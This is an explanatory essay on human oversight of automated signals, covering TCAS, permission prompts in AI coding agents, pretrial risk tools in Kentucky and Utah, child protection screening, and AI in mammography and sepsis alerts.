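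The third rule matters because a reviewer who sees only what the model saw may well repeat its mistakes, as people often did with the Serengeti images. Calling the customer gives her new evidence. The bank must also decide whether to show her the model's prediction before she forms her own view. Studies reviewed by Mastrianni and colleagues found that asking people to make a provisional decision first can make them less willing to accept AI recommendations, whether right or wrong. That would help oversight most where the model is often wrong, as it is likely to be in referred cases.

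If the bank records the outcomes of paused transfers, and not just the reviewer's name and the word "approved", it can estimate how often its reviewers err on those transfers and judge whether the band is in the right place.

### TCAS and the Überlingen collision

A pause works only if waiting is safe. Two aircraft on a collision course can't wait, so their crews need a message with a response agreed in advance. The traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS) on airliners has two main kinds of message. A traffic advisory alerts the crew to a nearby aircraft so that they can look for it and be ready to act. A resolution advisory tells them how to avoid it, for example by climbing or descending. If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate their advice, so that one crew gets "climb" and the other "descend". Each instruction is safe only if the other crew does not do the opposite of its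 own.

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 freighter were converging at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the Tupolev's collision avoidance system (TCAS) issued an advisory to climb, and the Boeing's issued one to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who did not know about the advisories and repeated his instruction. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on the two aircraft.

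TCAS had detected the danger and given both crews compatible instructions, but the agreement about what to do when a person contradicted the system failed. The German accident investigators found that the rules and manuals on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. International rules now require pilots to follow a resolution advisory even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once the crew reports the advisory, the controller must stop trying to change the aircraft's path until the conflict is over.

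These rules largely remove the controller's power to override the system. That loss is reasonable when there are only seconds to act and people can die if one crew follows the plan and the other doesn't. Most referred cases are not so urgent, and one person's decision doesn't endanger another's. A loan officer usually has time to check a recommendation, and overruling it doesn't make another officer's decision dangerous. But her organisation still needs a rule for what she should do when systems conflict, for example when one clears an application and another pauses it.

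### Permission prompts in AI agents

Many AI agents ask for permission before taking some actions, such as running commands or editing files, and each request is a pause signal. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission prompts.

A 93% approval rate alone doesn't show that users have stopped checking. Suppose ten of 1,000 requests are harmful. One user refuses those ten and another 60 that she doesn't want. A second user refuses 70 at random and on average stops fewer than one of the harmful ones. Both approve 93%. To tell them apart, a developer needs to know what share of harmful requests each refuses, for example by testing them with requests they should reject.

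Prompts also become less useful as they accumulate, because people respond less to frequent alarms that are usually false. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of them may have switched from approving each step to supervising the agent more generally, which could be a better use of their attention.

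Supervision of this kind works only if the user can still undo the action when she notices the problem. She can restore an edited file from a saved copy, but she can't recall an email or recover a database that has no backup. Irreversible errors also do more harm, so under the referral rule they justify a pause at a lower probability of error.

A prompt for such an action needs the same details as the bank's pause. The user should know whether she is approving one command or every similar command for the rest of the session. If she is away, the agent should leave the irreversible step undone and continue only with work that doesn't depend on it. The designer must also decide in advance whether the agent will follow the user or her employer's policy if she approves a deletion that the policy forbids.

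## What have risk categories done in courts and child protection?

In the United States, a judge usually decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant can go home before trial, and on what terms. The judge may accept a promise to return to court or require money bail, and people who can't pay stay in jail. The decision often takes only a few minutes, and in many courts the judge sees or hears a risk category before making it.

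### From a criminal record to a recommended condition

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) describes the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment, a checklist that Kentucky's courts used from 2011 to 2013. A court officer interviewed the defendant and added up points for the answers to yes-or-no questions, mostly about criminal history. A total of 0 to 5 points meant "low" risk, 6 to 13 "moderate" and 14 to 24 "high". The officer then phoned a judge and gave the category but not the points, so the judge could not tell a defendant with 6 points from one with 13.

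The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of US jurisdictions use, has an extra step that turns its scores into a recommendation about release, bail and monitoring. From a defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history, it scores the risks of missing court and of a new arrest from 1 to 6 each, and gives a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent arrest. The scores mean the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction has its own framework for turning them into a recommendation, according to *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026). Local courts, public defenders, prosecutors and others together choose the recommendation for each combination of the two 1-to-6 scores, according to *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022).

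Two invented counties illustrate what this can mean for a defendant.

| New-arrest score | Missed-court score | County A recommends | County B recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Release on a promise to return | Release on a promise to return |
| 4 | 2 | Release on a promise to return | Release with monitoring |
| 4 | 5 | Release with monitoring | Cash bail |
| 6 | 6 | Cash bail | Cash bail |

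A defendant with PSA scores of 4 and 5 is released in County A but may stay in jail in County B, even though the risk rating is the same. The recommendations differ because the counties disagree about how much risk justifies bail, not because either one is a prediction error. Setting any threshold requires this kind of value judgment.

In Kentucky, the state legislature decided where to draw the line. A law that took effect in June 2011 recommended that judges require no money bail from defendants with low or moderate risk scores. About 90% of cases qualified, but judges had previously required no money in only 32%. Albright calculates that to match existing practice, the legislature would have had to set the cutoff at 3 points instead of 13. The checklist and the ranking of defendants would have been the same with either cutoff.

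Legislators can also give a risk band more legal force. A Kentucky bill, in committee in January 2026, would limit money bail to certain high-risk defendants (LegiList, *HB 327*, 2026). Under the text published by the Kentucky Legislature, officials would also have to validate the assessment tool regularly and adjust it to predict accurately across races, ethnicities and genders.

### What a recommendation adds to a label

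Kentucky's 2011 law provides an unusual test of whether a recommendation itself affects judges' decisions. The law added a recommendation but kept the same checklist and bands, and judges could already hear the bands before the law took effect. If a recommendation only informs judges about risk, adding one should not have changed their decisions.

Albright examined about 131,000 initial bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, using high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation, as the comparison group. For other defendants, the recommendation raised the share released without money bail by 15 percentage points, from 31%. It had a similar effect for people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. The judge on the phone would have known that these defendants were low-risk, so the judge can't have learned much about them from the recommendation.

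Albright also compared defendants on either side of the line between 13 and 14 points. Defendants one point apart should be much alike, so a gap in how judges treat them probably comes from something that changes at the line. After the law took effect, defendants just below the line were 13.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it. But both the label and the recommendation changed at this line, and defendants just above it were also more likely to have a previous felony conviction. Before the law, when there was no recommendation, the gap was 6.1 percentage points. Albright therefore estimates the recommendation's own effect as the difference, 7.6 percentage points, which is large relative to the 16% of defendants with 14 points who avoided money bail.

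This estimate relies on only three months of data from before the law. The law also required judges to consider the risk bands, which some may have ignored until then. Albright estimates the effect at 6.2 points after allowing for this.

Comparing defendants on either side of the line between 5 and 6 points gives a better measure of the label's effect, because the recommendation is the same for both groups. After the law took effect, defendants just inside the "low" band were 8.3 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just inside the "moderate" band. Cowgill made the same kind of comparison in *The Impact of Algorithms on Judicial Discretion* (2018), and Albright cites his finding that a change of risk label affects criminal proceedings. Such comparisons apply only to people near a boundary, but their labels are also the most arbitrary.

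Albright's explanation is that judges who follow a recommendation can share the blame with the legislature if a released defendant commits a crime. McLaughlin and Spiess's model, in which a judge suffers more for errors made against advice, predicts the same behaviour. Judges may instead have changed their decisions because the recommendation was written into a statute, or because they now had to give a reason for departing from it, though a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. A recommendation from a county's software vendor might have less effect.

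The effect also faded. Megan Stevenson, who studied the same law in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), told The Intercept (2020) that judges "were going back to their prior ways". By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the initial effect had disappeared. Nobody oversaw how judges used the scores, and judges faced no penalty for ignoring them. Albright's data end in mid-2013, so they cover only the first two years.

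This decline is hard to explain by protection from blame alone, since the law still let judges share the blame. Perhaps some judges complied at first because the law was new and they expected someone to check. Whatever the reason, an evaluation that ends after a few months could greatly overstate a category's long-term effect.

### Randomised trials of the PSA

Kentucky changed its rules for everyone at once, so researchers had to infer the effect from comparisons between groups. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the order in which cases entered the system determined, in effect at random, whether the judge received the PSA. Over 30 months from 2017 to 2019, judges chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires no money up front. Judges always had a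 police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard from the defence about the defendant's job, family and time in the area.

According to the summary in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), giving judges the PSA had a negligible average effect on their decisions. Judges became more lenient towards women, while their treatment of men hardly changed. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found no improvement in the accuracy of the judges' decisions, and the PSA's recommendations alone did worse than the judges.

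An average effect near zero doesn't prove that judges ignored the tool. If it makes them more lenient in 50 cases and harsher in another 50, the average doesn't change, but 100 people receive a different decision. The result also depends on who the judges are. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulated judges to examine how differences in their responsiveness could shift this trial's estimate. According to *Longitudinal Causal Inference with Selective Eligibility* (2024), the early analyses covered only each person's first arrest, because a judge's first decision can affect whether the person is arrested again and so returns to the study. These analyses therefore don't show how judges use the PSA for people who are arrested repeatedly.

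The problem may lie in the recommendation rules as well as in how judges use them. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) uses the Dane County data to look for scoring and recommendation rules that would lead to better decisions and be as transparent as the existing ones.

A similar trial in four Utah counties had a clearer effect. Imai, Shin and colleagues report on 9,855 cases, again only first arrests. The PSA recommended release without cash bail in about two thirds of them. The figures below are derived from their published shares.

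| | Judges without the PSA | Judges with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Imposed cash bail when the PSA favoured release | 80% | 72% |
| Released the defendant when the PSA did not favour it | 15% | 16% |
| Released the defendant, all cases | 18% | 24% |
| Defendant rearrested within two years, all cases | 16% | 17% |

Judges who saw the PSA released more people, nearly all of whom it recommended releasing. The difference in rearrests is small enough to be due to chance. But judges who saw the PSA still rejected its recommendation to release in almost three quarters of cases.

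Utah's judges may have responded more than Dane County's because they had less information about each case. They decided from a paper file, with no hearing and no lawyers, so nine facts about age and criminal history could add more to what they knew. This explanation is a guess, because the counties also had different judges and different rules for turning scores into recommendations.

### Which overrides help

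When judges depart from a recommendation so often, it matters whether they do so in the right cases. This is hard to measure because, although the court eventually learns whether someone released against advice returned to court and stayed out of trouble, nobody learns what someone detained against advice would have done. A count of bad outcomes therefore includes mistaken releases but misses most mistaken detentions.

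Angelova, Dobbie and Yang developed a way around this problem in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2025). Most judges in their data did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, but a small minority did better. The better judges seemed to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to react less to prominent events. Albright cites the same researchers' related finding that judges make harsher decisions after a local defendant in an unrelated case is arrested for a violent crime.

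A court trying to improve decisions could therefore do harm by limiting every judge to the same number of overrides. Suppose ten judges each make 100 overrides, and nine of them are right 45 times while one is right 70 times. Only 475 of the 1,000 overrides are right, which is fewer than half. Banning all overrides would raise the total number of correct decisions, but it would also lose the 70 corrections made by the one judge who provides useful oversight. The court could instead find out what that judge looks at and give the others the same information.

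### The triage score

All the tools described so far estimate what will happen if the judge releases the defendant. A judge choosing between release and bail also needs to know whether bail would change the outcome.

Two defendants might each have a 40% chance of rearrest if released without bail. Cash bail would reduce the first defendant's risk to 10% but leave the second's at 40%. If a rearrest counts as 1 unit of harm and imposing bail counts as 0.2, bail lowers the expected harm from 0.40 to 0.30 for the first defendant but raises it from 0.40 to 0.60 for the second. A risk band puts both defendants in the same category, so a threshold on that band will produce the wrong recommendation for one of them.

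Imai, Shin and colleagues propose a "triage score" to distinguish such cases. It would estimate the chance that a defendant belongs to each of four groups:

- people who would not be rearrested under either decision ("safe")
- people who would be rearrested only if released without bail ("preventable")
- people who would be rearrested only if the judge imposed bail ("backlash")
- people who would be rearrested either way ("hopeless")

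A jurisdiction would then assign a value to each decision for each group. It could add a penalty for regret when a judge imposes bail on someone who would have stayed out of trouble anyway.

The main obstacle is that nobody can observe the same person under both decisions. Imai, Shin and colleagues assume that, after accounting for everything in the file, the judge's choice is unrelated to anything else that affects rearrest. This assumption is more plausible in Utah than in most courts because the judges worked from documents that the researchers also obtained, including the arresting officer's statement.

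So far the triage score is only a framework. Imai, Shin and colleagues did not build one for any court or explain how to. They used the framework to compare judges with and without the PSA under many sets of values, and neither group did better under all of them. The more weight they gave to avoiding cash bail, the more often the judges with the PSA did better, which is expected because those judges imposed less of it.

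A triage score could improve recommendations, but it might be harder to oversee than a risk band. A judge can check whether a defendant missed court twice, but the file contains much less to help the judge check an estimate of how that defendant would respond to bail. If a county reduced the four estimates to a single word, such as "bail", that word would depend on more predictions and value judgments than an ordinary risk band, and the judge would see none of them.

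### Child protection screening in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, child protection hotline staff decide whether to "screen in" a report of possible abuse or neglect, meaning to open an investigation. Since 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has used county records to give reports a score from 1 to 20, based mainly on the predicted chance that the authorities will remove a child from home within two years. Removal is an official decision, so it measures harm to the child only indirectly.

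The county made screening in "mandatory" for the highest scores, although a supervisor can override the rule. Scores that are wrongly high are therefore harder to correct than scores that are wrongly low, because a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close a report with a very high score but not to investigate one with a low score. The rule makes sense if the county considers a missed case of serious harm much worse than an unnecessary investigation, but it puts the burden of the tool's false alarms on families and on staff who have to argue against the score.

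For a time, a software fault made the tool show some incorrect scores. To see whether staff noticed the errors, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova compared these scores with the ones the tool should have shown (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020). Staff were not simply ignoring the tool, since their decisions had changed after the county introduced it. But they were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it.

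This is some of the best field evidence that people can catch a system's errors, because the errors were real and nobody had warned the staff about them. Staff were also well placed to notice these errors, because the score didn't fit the facts of the case, and they had the caller's account and could look into the family's history. If the county's records were misleading about a family, the score and the worker's judgment could easily both be wrong in the same way. Staff also saw the score as well as the word "mandatory", so the study can't show whether they would have caught as many errors from the category alone.

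Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial of a similar tool in another US county (*The Impact of Algorithmic Tools on Child Protection*, 2022). They reported that fewer children went to hospital with injuries when child protection workers had access to the tool's predictions. This result is more informative than how often staff agreed with the tool, because it measures harm to children. But the trial compared having the tool with not having it, so it can't show that a mandatory category caused the benefit.

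### Do categories make decisions more consistent?

Many officials adopted these tools hoping to treat similar people alike. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) describe the hope that the tools will standardise pretrial detention and sentencing decisions, but add that their effects depend crucially on how judges use them.

Kentucky's recommendation made bail decisions less consistent between Black and white defendants. Before the 2011 law, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores were about equally likely to avoid money bail. Afterwards, white defendants were about 10 percentage points more likely to avoid it. Albright estimates that the recommendation raised the rate of lenient decisions by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants.

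Most of this gap came from differences between judges. Judges responded less to the recommendation when they saw more Black defendants, by 4.1 points for every 10-point increase in the Black share. On that trend, a judge whose defendants were 35% Black would have responded about 12 points less than one whose defendants were 5% Black, a large difference compared with the average effect of 15 points. Albright suggests that a recommendation may protect judges less from political criticism in more racially mixed places, but differences in judges' experience, their elections or local crime could also explain the pattern.

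If judges had followed every recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, because more of them had high scores. The actual difference was 9.3 points. Following every recommendation would have made decisions more uniform and reduced the racial gap, but it would also have prevented judges from correcting the checklist's errors.

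The pattern also appears outside this reform. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice* uses state court data to show that release practices differ greatly between Kentucky's counties. In *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?*, Shang (2025) summarises research finding that New York City judges neither follow their assessment tool's recommendations nor treat people of different races consistently.

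The Utah trial gives slightly more support to the hope that the tool makes judges more consistent. Judges without the PSA made the decision it would have recommended in about 42% of cases, and judges with it did so in about 48%. However, judges who agree more with a tool don't necessarily agree more with each other. If two judges each agree with the tool 40% of the time and one of them starts agreeing 60% of the time, average agreement with the tool goes up while the judges move further apart, as happened in Kentucky.

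### How much risk does "high risk" mean?

A common worry is that officials who see "high risk" will imagine a much greater danger than the data support. Kentucky's judges saw the label without a probability, so they could conclude only that a "high" defendant was riskier than a "moderate" one. About 10% of cases were rated high, and a defendant in the riskiest tenth of a group can still be unlikely to offend.

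In the Utah data, about 22% of the defendants whom the PSA did not recommend for simple release were rearrested within two years, compared with about 14% of those it did recommend. These figures don't measure the risk exactly, since people can't be rearrested while they are in jail and the first group included about a third of all defendants, many of whom would not be in a court's highest band. But a judge who took the lack of a release recommendation to mean "will probably reoffend" would greatly overestimate the risk.

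It is harder to tell from court records whether judges think this. Suppose a judge imposes bail on a defendant labelled "high risk" whose true chance of rearrest is 25%. The judge may believe the chance is 60% and consider needless bail as bad as a wrongful release. Or the judge may know the chance is 25% but consider a wrongful release four times as bad as needless bail, and so impose bail whenever the chance exceeds 20%. The decision is the same in both cases, though the judge has misread the label only in the first. Albright's boundary comparisons have the same ambiguity, because a label can affect a judge's fear of blame as well as the judge's estimate of risk.

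To separate the two, researchers would have to ask judges what probability they attach to each label and compare the answers with local outcomes. Even if the judges' estimates were far too high, correcting them might not make bail much less common, because about 60% of cash bail decisions by Utah judges who saw the PSA concerned people it had recommended for release.

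## What have flags done in hospitals and cancer screening?

Medical studies can show more clearly than court studies whether AI signals help people catch errors, because doctors often find out later whether a judgement was right. A court never learns what a detained defendant would have done if released, whereas a biopsy shows whether a suspicious shadow was cancer, and many tumours that a screening programme misses are discovered within a couple of years.

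### Radiologists who saw full probabilities

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested an AI that gave exact probabilities and no categories. (Agarwal and Moehring also ran the fact-checking experiment mentioned earlier.) In the study, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past Stanford patients, gave the probability of each abnormality and said whether it called for treatment or follow-up. They read some X-rays with probabilities from CheXpert, an AI trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays, some with the patient's clinical history, some with both and some with neither. The clinical history, which CheXpert doesn't use, included information such as the doctor's notes and laboratory results.

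Radiologists differ greatly in skill, so each one worked under all four conditions. In the largest group, 159 radiologists each read 60 cases, 15 per condition. Another 33 read the same 60 cases four times, at least two weeks apart, and 35 read 50 cases first without the AI and then with it. Most of these abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers scored the answers against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

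By that standard, CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists took its predictions into account, moving their probabilities 18% closer to the AI's, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Clinical history, by contrast, cut their average error by 4%.

The average was flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists did better when the AI gave a very low probability of an abnormality, and worse when it gave a probability in the middle of the range. The AI also improved the assessments of radiologists who would have been unsure on their own, and worsened those of radiologists who would have been confident that nothing was wrong.

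Agarwal and colleagues trace this pattern to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, with an estimated exponent of 0.26, compared with 0.88 for their own evidence. They therefore treated AI evidence that favoured an abnormality by sixteen to one as if the ratio were about two to one. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they had already seen in the same X-ray. This second mistake caused the harm, since under-weighting alone would only have reduced the benefit.

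Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients. A radiologist sees a shadow and puts the chance at 60%, while the AI reports 30%. Because 30% is three times the usual risk, a radiologist who treats it as independent evidence will raise her estimate, to about 67% with the weights from the experiment. But the AI has analysed the same shadow, and if it normally gives such shadows a higher score, 30% is a reason to lower her estimate. The researchers estimate that treating the AI's score and their own reading as independent leads radiologists to adjust in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments.

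Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should read each case, given how the radiologists behaved. Their best arrangement gives most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. Even when a missed abnormality is considered extremely harmful, radiologists read only about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. This would improve accuracy by the experiment's measure, but nobody could notice the AI's errors in the other half.

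### A system that stays silent when it is unsure

If intermediate predictions cause the harm, a designer can withhold them. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that withholds them in German breast screening. The study, known as PRAIM, covered 461,818 women at 12 sites.

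In Germany, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms. If either finds something suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall her for further tests. The AI system, Vara MG, computes a score between 0 and 1 but shows radiologists only one of three outputs:

- A "normal" tag, which appears in the worklist before the radiologist reads the scan. The developers set the threshold so that about 60% of scans would get it.
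- No mark, when the AI is not confident either way.
- A "safety net" alert, for the most suspicious 1.5% or so. The radiologist first reads the scan without help. If she calls it normal, the system marks the suspicious area and asks her to review her decision.

The safety net produced few alerts, and radiologists did not simply obey them.

| Women in the AI group | Number |
|---|---|
| Screened | 260,739 |
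| Score high enough for the safety net | 3,959 |
| Radiologist called the scan normal, so the alert appeared | 2,233 |
| Radiologist changed her assessment | 1,077 |
| Recalled for tests | 541 |
| Diagnosed with cancer | 204 |

One alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, a high yield in a programme that finds cancer in about one woman in 160. Eisemann and colleagues state that these 204 cancers would otherwise have gone undetected, although the second radiologist might have caught some of them. Radiologists rejected 1,156 of the alerts, and only follow-up can show how many of those women had cancer.

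The "normal" tags also test oversight, because a radiologist has to overrule the AI to find a cancer in a scan it tagged normal. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 scans tagged normal. In the control group, where the system computed the tag but didn't show it, radiologists found 25 among 107,164 such scans. At that rate, the AI group would have found about 36, so the tag may have led radiologists to overlook some cancers.

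The evidence for this is weak. The numbers are so small that the gap is close to what chance could produce. Radiologists in both groups also sent about 5% of these scans to a consensus conference, so the tag didn't make them less willing to raise a suspicion. Even if the tag caused the whole gap, the loss would be about 16 cancers, far fewer than the safety net found.

After statistical adjustment, screening detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without.

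The adjustment matters because radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI software, and they could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the tagged scans with the AI software and switched to their older software for the rest, which left more suspicious scans in the control group. The researchers had to change their analysis plan to correct for this. Before the correction, the AI group's detection rate was only slightly higher (6.4 against 6.0), and its recall rate was clearly higher (44.5 against 38.4). The finding that AI did not increase recalls therefore depends on the correction. A placebo check for leftover bias found almost none, but a randomised trial would not have needed the correction. The research team included staff of Vara, the company that makes the system.

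More detection isn't always a benefit. Much of the increase was in ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to a milk duct, some of which would never become dangerous. The detection rate for this condition rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. The rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, was not statistically significant.

PRAIM did not measure how much work the system saved overall. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on scans tagged normal and 67 on the others, but they would probably have read the easy scans faster anyway. The researchers estimated what would happen if radiologists did not read the scans tagged normal. Readings would fall by 56.7%, and cancer detection would still be 16.7% higher than without AI. In the AI group, this would have avoided 1,905 recalls but missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found despite the tag, or about 95 avoided recalls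 for each missed cancer.

### Risk scores that decide how many people look

The Swedish MASAI trial avoided PRAIM's self-selection by randomly assigning 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to ordinary reading by two radiologists. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure, in which the AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists saw the score from the start. The AI also marked suspicious areas on scans scored 8 or more, but radiologists were told to turn on these marks only after reading the images themselves. They were also told to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the AI's finding was obviously false.

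*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the scores as a way to create a "beneficial bias" in radiologists. They should be more willing to recall a woman when they know her scan is high-risk, and less willing when they know it is low-risk. This is a deliberate version of the shift in criterion that Benk and Miller found with AI recommendations. It makes sense when the score is accurate, since a radiologist should need less evidence from the image when the risk is already high.

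AI-supported screening found 338 cancers, 29% more than the 262 found in the control group. False positives barely changed (772 against 765), and the number of readings fell by 44%. The radiologists recalled only 39% of the women in the top risk group, despite the instruction, so they did not just follow the flags. But some of the women they did not recall may have had cancer, so dismissing many flags doesn't prove that they dismissed the right ones.

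The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a scan was judged normal and before the woman's next screening, or within two years of her last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents this as 12% fewer interval cancers, 82 against 93. But the difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. AI-supported screening did meet the trial's safety standard, which allowed an increase of up to 20%.

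Sensitivity, here the share of screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity, the share of healthy women cleared, stayed at 98.5%. The gain comes mostly from the 76 extra cancers detected at screening, since there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might have surfaced at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm. Longer follow-up would help distinguish the two.

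Because MASAI changed the number of readers, the information they had beforehand and the marks they saw afterwards together, its results support the whole procedure but can't show how much each part contributed. The trial also used one AI system, one make of mammography machine and 16 mostly experienced radiologists at a single reading centre.

### Signals before and after the reader's own judgment

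A signal shown before a radiologist reads a scan can anchor her judgment and lead her to look for evidence that supports the signal, whereas one shown afterwards prompts her to check a judgment she has already made. PRAIM and MASAI each used both kinds of signal.

In PRAIM, this timing gives less protection when the AI wrongly clears a scan than when it wrongly suspects cancer. The radiologist has already read the scan when she sees a false alert, so she can compare it with her own impression. But she sees a "normal" tag before she reads the scan, and radiologists spent no more than about 16 seconds on half of the scans with that tag. The safety net can't help with cancers the AI has missed. Designers could protect against these errors by hiding the "normal" tag until the radiologist has finished, but she would then save less time.

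Later signals also interrupt less often. No alert appeared in 1,726 of the 3,959 safety-net cases, which by the study's definition means the radiologist had already found the scan suspicious.

A third approach hides the signal from the first readers, which prevents anchoring in their readings. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) describes ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. A scan with a high enough AI score went to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The study found that one radiologist plus the AI detected about 4% more cancers than two radiologists did.

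That is much less than MASAI's 29%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that showing AI information to readers may be part of the reason, and they also mention the different software. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) combines these two studies with a Korean one and gets an average increase of 13%, but advises against using the figure because the studies addressed different questions.

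None of these studies randomised the timing of the signal. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, 35 radiologists saw the AI's prediction only after their own reading, but their results can't isolate the effect of timing either, because a second look at an X-ray may change the answer by itself. The most direct evidence comes from the studies that Mastrianni and colleagues reviewed, in which people who decided first resisted both good and bad advice. That resistance was only partial in PRAIM, where radiologists changed their assessment after 48% of the alerts.

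### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors try to treat early with antibiotics. Hospitals use automated alerts to find patients who are developing it. One of the most common tools comes from Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records. More than half of US hospitals use the tool, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

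In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the Epic model on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At the threshold they studied, the model generated alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%).

About 12% of the stays with an alert therefore involved sepsis. The absence of an alert was even less informative. It lowered the chance of sepsis only from 6.6% to 5.4%, which would have given a nurse almost no reason for reassurance.

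Many correct alerts were also for patients already getting proper care. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. A clinician would have had to check about 38 alerts to find one such patient.

Wong and colleagues conclude that the model creates a large burden of alert fatigue. They report how many alerts staff would face, but not how many staff ignored, how quickly they answered the rest or whether patients did better. Given the laboratory experiments on false alarms, busy staff would probably ignore many of the alerts.

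The accuracy of Epic's sepsis model is disputed. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and clinically unhelpful. Later research found that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, so the hospitals with the most sepsis may benefit least from it. A hospital can't assume that accuracy measured elsewhere will hold for its own patients.

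Adams and colleagues studied another system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), and reported in 2022 that patients with sepsis were less likely to die in hospital if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than if nobody confirmed it in that time, after adjusting for how ill they were. Every patient in the comparison had an alert, so the study doesn't show how they would have fared without the system. Clinicians may also confirm the clearest cases fastest, and a well-staffed ward will probably answer alerts sooner and treat patients better.

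### Differences in design and accuracy

PRAIM's safety net looks useful and the Epic model does not, even though a slightly smaller share of the safety net's alerts were true. About 9% of them led to a cancer diagnosis, while 12% of Epic alerts coincided with sepsis. The safety net's advantage is that it alerts radiologists only when they have just called a scan normal, so every true alert can correct a mistake. Most of the Epic model's true alerts concerned patients who had received antibiotics in time. The safety net also interrupted radiologists on fewer than 1% of scans, while the Epic model flagged 18% of hospital stays.

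Alerts were also easier to check in breast screening than in sepsis care. The alert marked the suspicious area, radiologists typically spent about a minute and a half on these scans, and a biopsy could later show whether the area was cancer. A sepsis alert concerns a condition that is still developing, and Epic and its evaluators disagreed about which patients had it.

But the Epic model was also far less accurate. Given one hospital stay with sepsis and one without, it scored the stay with sepsis higher only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Delaying or rewording its alerts could not have caught the cases it missed, so its poor results are weak evidence about sepsis alerts from a better model.

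Accuracy alone isn't enough either. CheXpert scored 85% on the same kind of comparison and outperformed most of the radiologists, but showing them its probabilities did not help on average. These results don't establish that flags work better than probabilities, because MASAI's radiologists did well with a ten-level score. The chest X-ray experiment also differed from the screening studies in the disease, the AI, the standard of truth and the use of past cases instead of current patients. To isolate the effect of the format, researchers would have to give the same radiologists the same model's output on similar scans, and randomise whether they saw a probability or a flag and whether they saw it before or after their own reading.

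## How can anyone tell whether the human check is real?

Breast screening programmes can compare radiologists' decisions with later biopsies. Many lenders, employers and public agencies have no similar record of outcomes, yet European law will soon require effective human oversight of the AI systems they use for important decisions.

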